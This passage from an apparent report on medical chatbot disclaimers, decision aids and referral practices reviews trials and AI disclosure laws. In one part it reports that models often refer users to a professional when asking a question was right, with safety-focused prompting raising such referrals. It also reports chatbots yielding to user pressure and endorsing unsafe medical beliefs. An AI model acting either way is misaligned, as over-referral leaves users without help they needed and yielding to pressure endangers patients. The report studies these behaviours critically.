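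Disclaimers that appear in only some answers may not mark the harmful ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found that, for DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer had almost no relation to the share that could do harm. Ten cases are few, but a user would be unwise to assume an answer is safe because it has no disclaimer.

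Cautious language does not make an answer safe, either. *MedPRESS* (2026) describes a test in which users press medical chatbots to accept unsafe beliefs. Many of the unsafe answers mentioned risks or recommended professional care, but then told the user they could go ahead under certain conditions, sometimes with advice on dosing. A company that measures safety by counting warnings would give these answers good scores.

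### Whether short disclaimers change decisions

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the familiar wording. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written so that either of two diagnoses was plausible. After choosing one, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. Half the students saw a prominent warning with the explanation. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

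The trial is weaker evidence against warnings than its title suggests. The students were not laypeople, and they gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research. Only 15% followed the advice anyway, so a warning had little room to reduce that figure. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data fit anything from the warning halving the odds that students changed their minds to more than doubling them. Because the cases were ambiguous, changing one's mind was neither right nor wrong, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped students judge the advice.

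The evidence from users of medical chatbots is also weak. In *But it sounded confident*, disclaimers were modestly and inconsistently linked to people's willingness to seek a second opinion. They made no difference for a rash that seemed low-risk. Yet in written comments, participants asked for more explicit statements of the chatbot's limits, especially in serious cases.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports the best result for a fixed disclaimer. The researchers had 400 American adults answer two hard reasoning questions from the law school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good about half the time, and answered again. After every piece of advice, one group saw the same sentence telling them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem,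 because the AI "may not have complete information about your context".

On the reasoning questions, the results for people whose first answer differed from the advice were as follows.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.17 | 1.62 |

The ratio improved by more than chance would easily explain, but neither of the measures in the rows above it clearly did. In the jar task, the disclaimer did not clearly improve the ratio. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so one good result could still be luck, and the disclaimer did not clearly raise the share of correct final answers.

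If the effect is real, the disclaimer probably worked by prompting some people to reread the question, since a sentence that never varies contains no information about which advice is wrong. A reasoning question contains everything needed to answer it, so rereading it can expose bad advice. Looking again at a photograph of a jar helps much less, as does rereading a question about a drug dose, unless the user can consult the leaflet or a pharmacist. A disclaimer that asks people to check may therefore help most where they can check for themselves, such as by comparing an assistant's summary of a tenancy agreement with the agreement.

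Participants saw the sentence only four times in a session of about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, and suggest that disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best.

### Risk cards in place of a single line

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of giving people much more than a one-line warning. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards. Each card contained the name of a risk, a brief explanation, a health conversation in which the risk occurred, and a description of what was wrong with the reply. Participants had to wait five seconds before moving on, then rate how important the risk was and say whether they had known about it.

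Some of the four card groups saw risks from a general list of LLM harms, and others from a list specific to health. Half the groups also saw cards explaining why the risks arise, for example because an LLM generates text by probability. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about their trust in such tools.

| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence about when to rely |
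|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the generic disclaimer | Down 0.45 standard deviations (from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale) | No clear change (3.97 and 3.85) |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | Down a further 0.26 | No clear change |
| Cards with explanations of causes, compared with cards without | Down 0.21, which could be chance | No clear change |

Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did, even though the general cards also used health examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that illustrating a general risk with a medical example differs from describing what can go wrong in medical use.

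The cards also made people less inclined to choose an LLM over a search engine for medical questions and for help with living with an impairment, but did not clearly do so for advice on a healthy lifestyle. A notice about factual errors may matter little to people seeking emotional companionship, for which participants preferred LLMs to search engines whether or not they had seen the cards.

In the group without cards, people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust and confidence closer to those of better-informed people. Only those who already knew more became more confident after seeing the cards, while people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. These patterns come from exploratory tests, and the measure of knowledge was a two-question quiz.

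Zhou and colleagues predicted that the cards would increase confidence, and they treat the lack of an increase as a shortcoming. But a badly informed person who becomes less sure of when to rely on an assistant may have learned something. The researchers did not measure whether participants' decisions improved. Participants never had to accept or reject correct and incorrect answers, so the fall in trust could mean less overreliance, more underreliance or both.

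Their written comments show where the steps from warning to decision failed. Many had known that LLMs make mistakes but not how convincing the mistakes could be, and one had thought some of the sample replies were fine until reading the card's explanation of the problem. Some misread the examples, and one took a chatbot's mention of a user's age as proof that it was secretly collecting data. Others did not believe the cards applied to them because their own chatbot gave better answers, which one attributed to paying $20 a month for it. Many resolved to verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how.

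The experiment shows that people's trust can change when researchers pay them to read several cards. Every group saw the generic line, so the experiment doesn't measure its effect. If a company put the same cards in front of its chat window, many users would click through them, and no one has tested whether the effect lasts through a week of ordinary use.

### Stating a tool's limits or its accuracy

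A notice can also describe the limits of a particular tool. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 British adults to each rate 15 predictions by an AI that examines photographs of moles for skin cancer. Beforehand, one group got little information, three groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, and a fifth learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

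Learning about the weakness made no clear difference to people's overall trust in the system once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. It did change how they rated individual predictions compared with the group that got little information, on some measures but not all. Ratings did not match the AI's performance any better as people saw more cases. Participants did not find out which predictions were right, and users of a real skin app seldom would either.

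Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they were told beforehand. The set of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far case ratings departed from the AI's actual performance, and the briefing added about 3%. Part of this gap arises because the measure depends on the AI's performance, which differed between sets. In the raw ratings, the briefing explained nearly as much of the variation as the case set did (5.4% and 6.4%). A briefing may therefore matter more than the first comparison suggests, though its influence is still small.

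Participants in that experiment also learned of the weakness without getting advice on how to handle it. Someone who learns that a blurred photograph can change the result could take three photographs and check whether the results agree, but only if the notice includes that advice.

Disclosure worked better in an experiment where people could choose among tools. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin cancer, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision alone or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label. The label was only partly reliable, because a third of the bad systems also had high accuracy scores.

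The labels changed which AI people chose, but not how often they used AI. When three or six in ten systems were bad, people who saw the labels got about one more decision in ten right. When nine in ten were bad, three of the four systems with high scores were bad, and the labels did not clearly increase correct decisions.

A separate group of 30 people had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty. They still let it make only 57.7% of their decisions, although it was right far more often than the researchers expected people to be on their own. People can rely too little on good advice even when they have full information about its quality.

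This market was artificial. Few products are right only 15% of the time, and participants learned at once whether each decision was correct. Still, the result shows a limit of the warning "AI can make mistakes." Every company can print it, so it gives users no reason to choose one assistant over another, or to use an assistant for one kind of question and a pharmacist for another. An accuracy figure could help with both choices if it came from trials with real users.

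### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose that a person is dealing with AI, which is a different fact from how the AI fails.

| Law | Who has to act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | A notice that generative AI produced a message about the patient's clinical information, and instructions for reaching a human | 1 January 2025 |
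| New York's AI companion law | Operators of AI companions | A notice that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation | 5 November 2025 |
| California AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | No wording that implies a licensed human is providing health advice | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled; for known minors, reminders at least every three hours | 1 January 2026 |
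| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of generative and high-impact AI | Advance notice that the service uses AI | 22 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI that interacts directly with people | A design that tells people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |

The European duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has the widest reach, but it probably adds the least for people who open ChatGPT, because the exception for obvious cases is likely to apply. It helps more on an insurer's or a bank's website, where a customer might mistake the chatbot for an employee. The duty does not require a warning in either place that the system may lack a fact the advice depends on.

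Another part of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure of limits. Providers of high-risk systems must give the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, instructions that cover accuracy and foreseeable risks, but the patient may never see them. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

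AB 3030 fits the evidence better because it pairs the notice with something the patient can do. If a clinic's software sends the man with atrial fibrillation a message about his tablets, the message must start by saying that AI generated it and must explain how he can reach a person. That gives him a way to check, which most of Zhou's participants could not describe for themselves. In an online chat, the notice must stay on display throughout, so people may stop noticing it, as they do with any permanent line.

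The notice could also lead the patient to dismiss a correct message. Kıyak's students gave little weight to advice they thought came from ChatGPT, although the trial had no group that got the same advice from a human. AB 3030 waives both requirements when a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This gives clinics a reason to have one check the content, which can remove errors rather than just warn about them. The law does not cover a consumer who asks ChatGPT the same question at home.

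AB 489 bars a company from giving its chatbot a title or manner of speaking that implies a licensed clinician is behind it, and it adds no warning. No trial described here tested such a ban, but the reasoning is sound, because a user who thinks a nurse is answering has no reason to heed a disclaimer about AI. The law doesn't restrict fluent, confident prose, so a chatbot can still sound expert without claiming a licence.

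The rules on companion chatbots require a reminder every three hours. This interrupts a long conversation, so people may notice it more than a line that is always on the screen. But the reminder tells them that the chatbot is not human, which most people who talk to one every night already know. SB 243 also requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which is one of the few duties in these laws to tell users anything about suitability. Either state's rules apply to a general-purpose assistant only if it counts as a companion.

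None of the six rules requires the company behind a general-purpose assistant to tell adults how often the assistant errs on questions like theirs, or what information about them it lacks. Lawmakers have some reason not to require this, because material limitations depend on the question and the person asking it, which makes them harder for an inspector to verify than whether a user is talking to a machine.

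### The case for keeping disclaimers

A small average effect can still be worthwhile when a warning takes almost no effort and reaches many people. Suppose users ask an assistant a million health questions and it gets 50,000 wrong. If a disclaimer led an extra 0.5% of users to check with someone who knew the answer, they would catch 250 errors. Another 4,750 people would have a short conversation with a pharmacist to check an answer that was right.

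None of these trials could have detected an effect that small. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, a trial would need about 80,000 decisions in each group to show that a warning cut the share of people who follow advice from 15.3% to 14.8%. Kıyak and colleagues had 558 decisions in total. Their trial is good evidence against a large effect in medical students, but it provides little evidence about a tiny effect in the public.

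The same arithmetic counts against a disclaimer when checking the advice causes delay. If an assistant correctly tells users to call an ambulance, a disclaimer that makes even a few of them wait for a second opinion could lead to deaths. A general disclaimer should never make users slower to see or follow urgent advice.

A standing disclaimer may also be justified even if it doesn't change users' behaviour, because no clinician reads an assistant's replies and users are entitled to know that when they agree to use it. This is true of every conversation, so a standing line is a reasonable place to say it. Removing the line might also suggest that someone had started checking the answers.

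The main danger in keeping disclaimers is that companies and regulators may treat them as enough. The usual line could do more for the man with atrial fibrillation if it named a limit he may not have thought of and a way around it, such as "This assistant can't see your medical records. Check any dose with your pharmacist." This would still be a disclaimer, because it would be the same for every answer about medicines. An assistant could show it at the first question about a medicine and again after a long gap, which might slow the fatigue of seeing it under every reply. Bo's disclaimer, the only one here with a promising result, also gave a reason and an instruction, but nobody has compared such wording with the usual line among people deciding about their own treatment.

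## What medical decision aids add to information

Hedges and warnings can show a user that an answer may be wrong, but the user still has to choose what to do. Medical researchers have spent more than twenty years developing and testing decision aids, which are tools to help people make that choice. A decision aid covers the options and how to choose between them, while an accurate answer can leave out some of the options or any guidance on choosing.

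### The parts of a decision aid

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* defines shared decision-making as a process in which a patient and a health professional recognise that there is a choice to make, compare the reasonable options, discuss the consequences and settle on a plan that fits the informed patient's preferences. The process suits choices with more than one reasonable option. The father whose toddler has swallowed a button battery has only one, so nobody should ask him to compare options.

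A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or web page that helps a patient take part in this process. Its basic parts appear in Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary from an organisation that reviews medical research. For the man with atrial fibrillation, they would look like this:

1. **The decision.** Should he take a blood thinner?
2. **The options.** He can take the drug, ask about another one, or take none. Carrying on as before counts as an option.
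3. **The benefits and harms.** Fewer people have a stroke on the drug, but more have a major bleed.
4. **His values.** An exercise might ask him to rate how much he fears each outcome.

Pittet, Delvallée and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management* that ordinary health education, unlike a decision aid, does not focus on one decision. A leaflet about atrial fibrillation can explain the condition well without mentioning that the patient has a decision to make. Cochrane stresses that a decision aid supplements the consultation with a clinician rather than replacing it.

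### What an aid has to disclose

The main quality criteria are the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS). In *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report the first update since 2013, which 202 patients, policymakers, researchers and clinicians from 26 countries voted on. Seven "qualifying" criteria determine whether something counts as a decision aid. They cover the four parts above and descriptions of the condition and the people the aid is for. An aid can meet the criterion on values either by asking patients what matters most to them or by describing what it is like to live with each outcome.

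Another ten criteria are "essential" for reducing the risk of biased decisions, and 54 more are desirable but optional. Three of the essential criteria apply only to screening tests. The policy brief by Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, lists the other seven. IPDAS does not cover chatbot answers specifically, so the right-hand column is only a suggestion.

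| Essential criterion | What it could mean for an assistant's answer |
|---|---|
| Uses the best available evidence | Take figures from a current guideline or review |
| Describes how likely users helped to develop it | The maker reports how it tested such answers with patients |
| Presents benefits and harms in a balanced way | Use the same group, period and kind of count for both |
| States who paid for it | Say whether anyone who profits from the choice paid the maker |
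| Cites its evidence | Link to each source |
| Gives its date | Give the date of the source, not just of the conversation |
| Explains how its makers will update it | Say whether the assistant searched for newer guidance |

The voters made it optional, rather than essential, for an aid to describe the uncertainty around its probabilities, for example by giving a range. An aid can therefore meet every essential criterion and still present a disputed figure as settled. An AI assistant should still describe this uncertainty, because no expert has reviewed the figures in its answer.

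Many published aids miss some of these criteria too. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health*, only 24 of 51 aids met all seven. A third had no update policy, and about a quarter did not name their funding source.

### What 209 trials found

The best evidence on decision aids comes from a Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. It covers 209 randomised trials on 71 decisions, with 107,698 participants. Each trial compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing. Many trials measured decisional conflict, meaning how uncertain, uninformed or unclear about their priorities people felt when choosing.

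| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
| Accurate perception of the risks | 1.94 times as many people | 25 | High |
| Choice that matched the person's informed values | 1.75 times as many people | 21 | Moderate |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 | High |
| Conflict from being unclear about values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 | High |
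| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as many people | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

Three of these effects are ratios, so their size in practice depends on the rate under usual care. If 30 in 100 people perceived the risks accurately under usual care, a ratio of 1.94 would mean about 58 did so with an aid. If only 10 did under usual care, it would mean about 19 with an aid.

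Of these outcomes, the match between choices and values best reflects whether a decision was good, since someone can score well on a quiz and still pick the option that suits them least. It is also the only outcome with less than high-certainty evidence, because only 21 of the 209 trials contributed data on it. The lack of an effect on regret is harder to interpret, because a man who chose sensibly may still regret his choice if he has a stroke.

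Aids that patients used before a consultation did not change its length, though only five small trials measured this. Aids that patients used during the consultation made it 1.5 minutes longer. The review calls for more research on costs and on whether patients stick with the option they chose.

Decision aids seem to help less when people already have good support. In *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction*, women felt about equally well informed with and without the aid. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, average decisional conflict fell from 56.6 to 9.9 after counselling alone and from 43.5 to 9.4 after counselling with an aid. Only 23 patients had the aid, but conflict was already so low after counselling alone that an aid could have reduced it only a little further.

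People who ask an assistant because they can't see a doctor may therefore have more to gain from a decision aid than well-supported patients, but they would be using it without the clinician it is meant to supplement.

### Why few clinics use them

In *Are Patient Decision Aids Used in Clinical Practice after Rigorous Evaluation?*, Stacey, Suwalska and colleagues (2019) asked researchers what had happened to 108 decision aids after their trials. Of these, 55% had gone unused and 28% had become part of routine care. The most common obstacles to using them were a lack of funding, outdated content and clinicians who disagreed with their use.

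Clinicians also doubt that an aid suits their own patients or expect it to take too long, according to *Implementing a patient decision aid, a process evaluation*. The extra minute and a half in the Cochrane review suggests this worry about time is somewhat exaggerated, although clinics also need time to organise the aids. In all 17 studies that *Many miles to go …* reviewed, clinics relied on staff to refer patients to an aid, and indifference was one of the problems.

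Whether a patient gets a decision aid depends heavily on the hospital. *Introducing Decision Aids into Routine Prostate Cancer Care in The Netherlands* covers 33 hospitals that each adopted one of three aids. 40% of eligible patients received one, but the share ranged from under 10% to over 80% across hospitals. The patients surveyed preferred concise or paper versions to an elaborate online one, and fewer than 10% of them had encountered any of the listed barriers to using an aid.

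Patients don't need a referral to use an assistant, because they can open it without anyone's help. But its figures can be out of date, like those in an old leaflet.

### Teach-back

A patient can read a good decision aid and still misunderstand something. Clinicians can check for this with teach-back, asking the patient to explain in their own words what they have understood. If something is missing or wrong, the clinician explains it differently and checks again. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, describe teach-back as a test of the clinician's explanation, not of the other person's memory. A clinician can make this clear by asking, "Did I explain that well? What would you tell your wife?"

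*Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes research in which doctors in training believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it 2.5% of the time. After training in the method, they used it 53% of the time. A company could have its assistant use teach-back in every serious conversation, so forgetfulness and lack of time would matter much less.

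The evidence that teach-back works is encouraging but limited. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 parents and other carers of children. They found moderate-certainty evidence that teach-back helped carers give medicines accurately and safely, and low-certainty evidence that it improved some kinds of knowledge about medicines. The trials usually combined teach-back with other help, such as picture instructions or a standard dosing syringe, so it is unclear how much teach-back itself helped.

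The same problem affects research on adults. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review, describes a heart failure programme in which the share of patients returning to hospital within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2%, but teach-back was only one part of it. Someone can also repeat an instruction correctly and then not follow it. In another study in the review, patients who gave correct teach-back answers were not clearly less likely to return to hospital.

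Teach-back may also work differently in a chat window, where the user can scroll up and copy the answer. A question that makes him apply the information, such as what he would do if he noticed black stools, might reveal more about what he understood. The trials tested clinicians talking to people, so a typed version may not have the same effect.

### What carries over to an assistant

Unlike a printed aid, an assistant can explain a point again in simpler words, answer questions that the aid's developers did not expect, and check what the user has understood. However, it may do none of these unless its maker has trained it to or the user asks. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, five LLMs gave 100 answers under their default settings. None met the target of a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12) or the target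 for disclosing details such as sources and dates.

The main objection is that the trial evidence comes from a very different product. The developers of a decision aid choose one decision, set out the options, gather outcome figures from research and finish the text before anyone relies on it. Experts can then check that text once for all its readers. An assistant writes a new answer each time, about almost any decision, and for most decisions nobody knows how often it is wrong. The Cochrane review covered 71 decisions, a tiny share of those people ask about. Copying the headings of a decision aid does not make an assistant as accurate as one, and a tidy list of options may even make a missing option harder to notice.

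This objection is much weaker when a reviewed aid already exists. The assistant can then take the options and figures from that aid, explain them and answer questions. When no aid exists, it can still use an aid's structure without inventing numbers. A tenant with an offer from her landlord, for example, has several options, including not replying, and things she cares about, such as staying near her child's school. The assistant could list what she stands to gain and lose under each option and say that it has no reliable odds. The trials here all concern health, so it is unknown whether this would improve decisions about law or money.

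### Language models that write or deliver decision aids

There is still little research on LLMs and shared decision-making. *A Relational Framework* mentions a review of 39 publications on AI in collaborative care planning, which were too varied to combine into an overall estimate of effect. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of health communication, found only five studies in which LLMs supported shared decisions.

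In October 2025, Pittet and colleagues tested what a patient might get without special effort by asking the free versions of five chatbots to generate a decision aid for people with endometriosis, a disease that often causes pelvic pain and infertility. They used an earlier version of the IPDAS criteria to compare the results with five aids that health experts had developed.

| Criterion | Expert aids that met it | Chatbot aids that met it |
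|---|---|---|
| States the decision and describes the options | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gives equal detail on benefits and harms | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Cites evidence | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gives a date | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Describes uncertainty about outcomes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| States an update policy | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| States the source of funding | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The chatbots reproduced the visible structure of a decision aid well but left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. Four of the five also included complementary therapies, which most of the expert aids did not. This is helpful because many patients use such therapies. But none of the chatbots described how uncertain the outcomes were, so a reader might think a poorly tested therapy had as much evidence behind it as a hormone treatment. Each chatbot got only one short request, and a more detailed one might have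 produced a better aid. The criteria also measure only whether an aid contains certain information, not whether that information is correct.

In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (2026), Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, to recommend treatments in ten real cases of childhood arthritis. Three specialists rated each result, giving 30 ratings on each measure. They found the output acceptable in 97% of ratings for safety and 97% for acknowledging the patient's preferences, but in only 70% for treatment appropriateness and 60% for factual consistency.

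A patient can easily see whether an aid has acknowledged her preferences, but not whether its facts are right. In three of the ten cases, the specialists objected that the tool recommended methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, to patients who had already taken it. The tool attributed earlier success to methotrexate alone when it had come from a combination of drugs. A patient who felt that the tool had considered her preferences might trust this recommendation too much.

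Other studies have measured how people feel about such tools. *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid* (2025) describes a system that adapts an existing guide, the Ottawa Personal Decision Guide, for men with prostate cancer. Its LLM retrieves relevant text before writing. Users rated its usability at 6.0 out of 7, and its clinical faithfulness score averaged 6.82 out of 7. The system is close to the compromise of explaining reviewed material. Its scores are promising, but only one clinical expert took part. In *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, 15 patients used an LLM that could draw on their health records, and their average health confidence score rose from 9.9 to 13.9. The study had no comparison group, and greater confidence helps only if it is justified.

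*Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a randomised pilot of a chatbot about genetic testing for hereditary cancer. People who used it had an average decisional conflict score of 33 out of 100, compared with 53 in the other group, and reported less regret. Knowledge rose by less than one point out of ten in both groups. The pilot was too small to settle anything, but a chatbot could plausibly make people more comfortable with a decision without teaching them much about it, so how they feel is not enough to show that they understand it.

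### A constructed exchange

The following exchange is invented and untested. The man with atrial fibrillation has told the assistant his age, his blood pressure and that he takes ibuprofen. He has started his blood thinner and wants to know whether to continue. The assistant's reply could combine the parts of a decision aid with the two limits that matter most to him.

| What the assistant writes | What the line does |
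|---|---|
| "You're deciding whether to stay on the blood thinner. Please keep taking it until you've spoken to your doctor or pharmacist." | States the decision and keeps him safe while he makes it |
| "I haven't seen your kidney results, and the right dose may depend on them." | Names the first material limitation |
| "I also don't know how your doctor weighed your risk of a stroke against your risk of a bleed, so nothing I say here means the prescription was wrong." | Names the second material limitation |
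| "You could stay on this drug, ask about a different blood thinner, or take none." | Lists the options, including no treatment |
| "Your answers suggest a score of 2 for both stroke and bleeding. Of 1,000 people like that, about 25 have a stroke in a year without a blood thinner, and 8 with one. About 7 have a major bleed without one, and 19 with one." | Gives the benefits and harms |
| "Those figures are from a 2016 English health service leaflet. Other research suggests that the drug may prevent only about half as many strokes." | Gives the source, its date and the uncertainty |
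| "Which do you fear more, a stroke or a major bleed? What makes you feel that way?" | Helps him clarify his values |

Suppose he replies that he fears a bleed more, because his brother nearly died of one on the same drug.

| What the assistant writes | What the line does |
|---|---|
| "I can see why that worries you. Did doctors find that your brother had a bleeding disorder? If so, tell your own doctor today. Ask your pharmacist today about replacing the ibuprofen too, because it makes bleeding more likely." | Turns his fear into a question and something he can do |
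| "I'd like to check that I explained the numbers clearly. How would you describe what the drug does, and what will you do next?" | Begins teach-back |

He answers that the drug makes 19 people in 1,000 bleed and that he will keep taking it and ring the pharmacist. His plan is right, but he has misread the number.

| What the assistant writes | What the line does |
|---|---|
| "That's a good plan. I should have been clearer about the 19, because about 7 of those people would have bled anyway. So how many extra bleeds does the drug cause, and how many strokes does it prevent?" | Explains again and checks again |

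If he answers 12 and 17, he has understood the comparison. Without teach-back, he might have kept thinking that the drug caused more bleeds than the strokes it prevented, and stopped taking it.

The first reply is long for a chat window, so the assistant could send the figures only after he has read the first few lines. If he mentions black stools or sudden weakness, the assistant should not follow this order, because he would need urgent care, not a comparison of options.

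### When the user wants a recommendation

Suppose the user reads the figures and writes, "I can't weigh these up. What should I do?" IPDAS calls for a neutral presentation, which works for a leaflet because the patient can take it to a doctor who is free to recommend something. An assistant that stayed neutral could leave him late at night with four numbers and no one to help him weigh them.

How firmly the assistant should answer depends partly on how much experts agree. In the childhood arthritis study, two pairs of the three specialists each recommended the same treatment in one case out of ten, and the third pair in none. A single confident recommendation would hide that disagreement. For atrial fibrillation, by contrast, the assistant can point to NICE's recommendation. Patients in the arthritis study mostly saw the tool's suggestions as something to discuss with their doctor, and one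 worried that the tool would give people a "false sense of superior knowledge".

The man's values may still change the answer, and a little arithmetic shows when. Let *w* stand for how bad he considers a major bleed compared with a stroke, so that *w* = 1 means equally bad. The drug prevents about 17 strokes for every 12 major bleeds it causes, so the net benefit per 1,000 people, measured in strokes, is

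17 − 12*w*.

This is positive if *w* is below about 1.4. If the drug prevents only 9 strokes, which is the lowest estimate, *w* has to be below 0.75.

| How he compares the two | Net benefit if the drug prevents 17 strokes | Net benefit if it prevents 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A stroke is twice as bad (*w* = 0.5) | 11 | 3 |
| Equally bad (*w* = 1) | 5 | −3 |
| A bleed is twice as bad (*w* = 2) | −7 | −15 |

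The calculation is crude, because strokes and bleeds vary in severity and he may care about other things, such as having to take a tablet every day. But it shows that refusing the drug could be reasonable for someone who dreads bleeding far more than a stroke. His fear should affect how much weight the advice gives to a bleed, but not the estimate of how likely one is. An assistant that simply agreed with him because of his brother's story would be confusing how much he fears a bleed with his risk of having one.

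He has asked not to do this weighing himself, so the assistant could do most of it for him:

> "I advise you to keep taking it. National guidance recommends offering a blood thinner to people with your score, and your doctor prescribed one. I also advise asking your pharmacist today about your ibuprofen and whether the dose suits your kidneys. If a bleed frightens you much more than a stroke that could leave you disabled, your doctor should know, because that could change the decision."

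## Stating scope limits and sending the user elsewhere

A scope limit marks where an assistant can no longer give dependable help, or where its maker doesn't intend it to help. For example, an assistant can't test a person's kidneys or change their prescription. When a question goes past such a limit, the user needs to know what to do instead.

### Four ways to respond to a limit

An assistant that reaches a limit can ask for a missing fact, answer with a condition, refer the user to someone else, or refuse.

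| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The fact could change the advice, the user probably knows it, and waiting for a reply is safe | "Do you take aspirin or any other painkiller?" |
| Answer with a condition | The user may not know the fact, and there are only one or two alternatives | "If you also take aspirin, your risk of bleeding is higher than this." |
| Refer | The advice depends on an examination, a record or a legal power that someone else has | "Your pharmacist can check the dose against your last kidney test." |
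| Refuse | Any answer would be too dangerous to act on | "I can't work out a dose of your wife's leftover morphine for you. An out-of-hours doctor can help with the pain tonight." |

Conditional advice helps only if the user can tell whether the condition applies. "If your kidneys are weak" is little use to a man who has never seen his kidney test results, so the assistant should refer him to someone who has them. An assistant that declines to answer should also tell the user where to get help, because a user who gets neither may guess. When advice is urgent, the assistant should give it before asking any questions, such as by telling a father whose toddler has swallowed a button battery to get emergency help.

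Models often refer people to a professional when they should ask a question first. Hua and colleagues gave each of 11 models 74 incomplete patient messages to which the right response was a question. With no added instructions, the models asked one in 19.0% of their replies and recommended a non-urgent visit to a professional in 34.6%. Telling the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented led them to ask more often, but also raised the share of replies recommending such a visit to 41.5%. The researchers cut replies off at about 225 words, which may have removed some questions at the end. Still, a referral is a poor substitute for a question when the answer might show that the person can stay at home or needs an ambulance.

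### A side effect of asking questions

Questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 people to each make three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. Each decision came with firm requirements, for example that someone could install the lock within a week. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The assistant's answers consisted of paragraphs that LLMs had generated in advance. The requirements stayed on the screen, and two of the three answers each person saw broke one requirement each.

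| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and accepted both right and wrong answers more readily, although their general trust in the assistant did not change. They were least careful about the topics the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with an error on one of those topics, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere.

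The experiment deliberately left out the main benefit of asking questions, which is that they can prevent errors. If 20 in 100 answers are wrong and people accept 39% of the wrong ones, they accept about 8 errors. If they accept 52% after answering questions, they accept the same number when 15 answers are wrong. Questions therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of the errors to reduce the number that users accept. Only a relevant question could plausibly do that, such as one about kidney disease when the user asks about a drug dose.

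These decisions were about earbuds and dinners, and people may read medical answers more carefully. But an assistant that has just asked about painkillers could guard against the effect by also saying what it still doesn't know, for example, "Thanks, that helps. I still haven't seen your kidney results, so please check the dose."

### Why a warning needs an action

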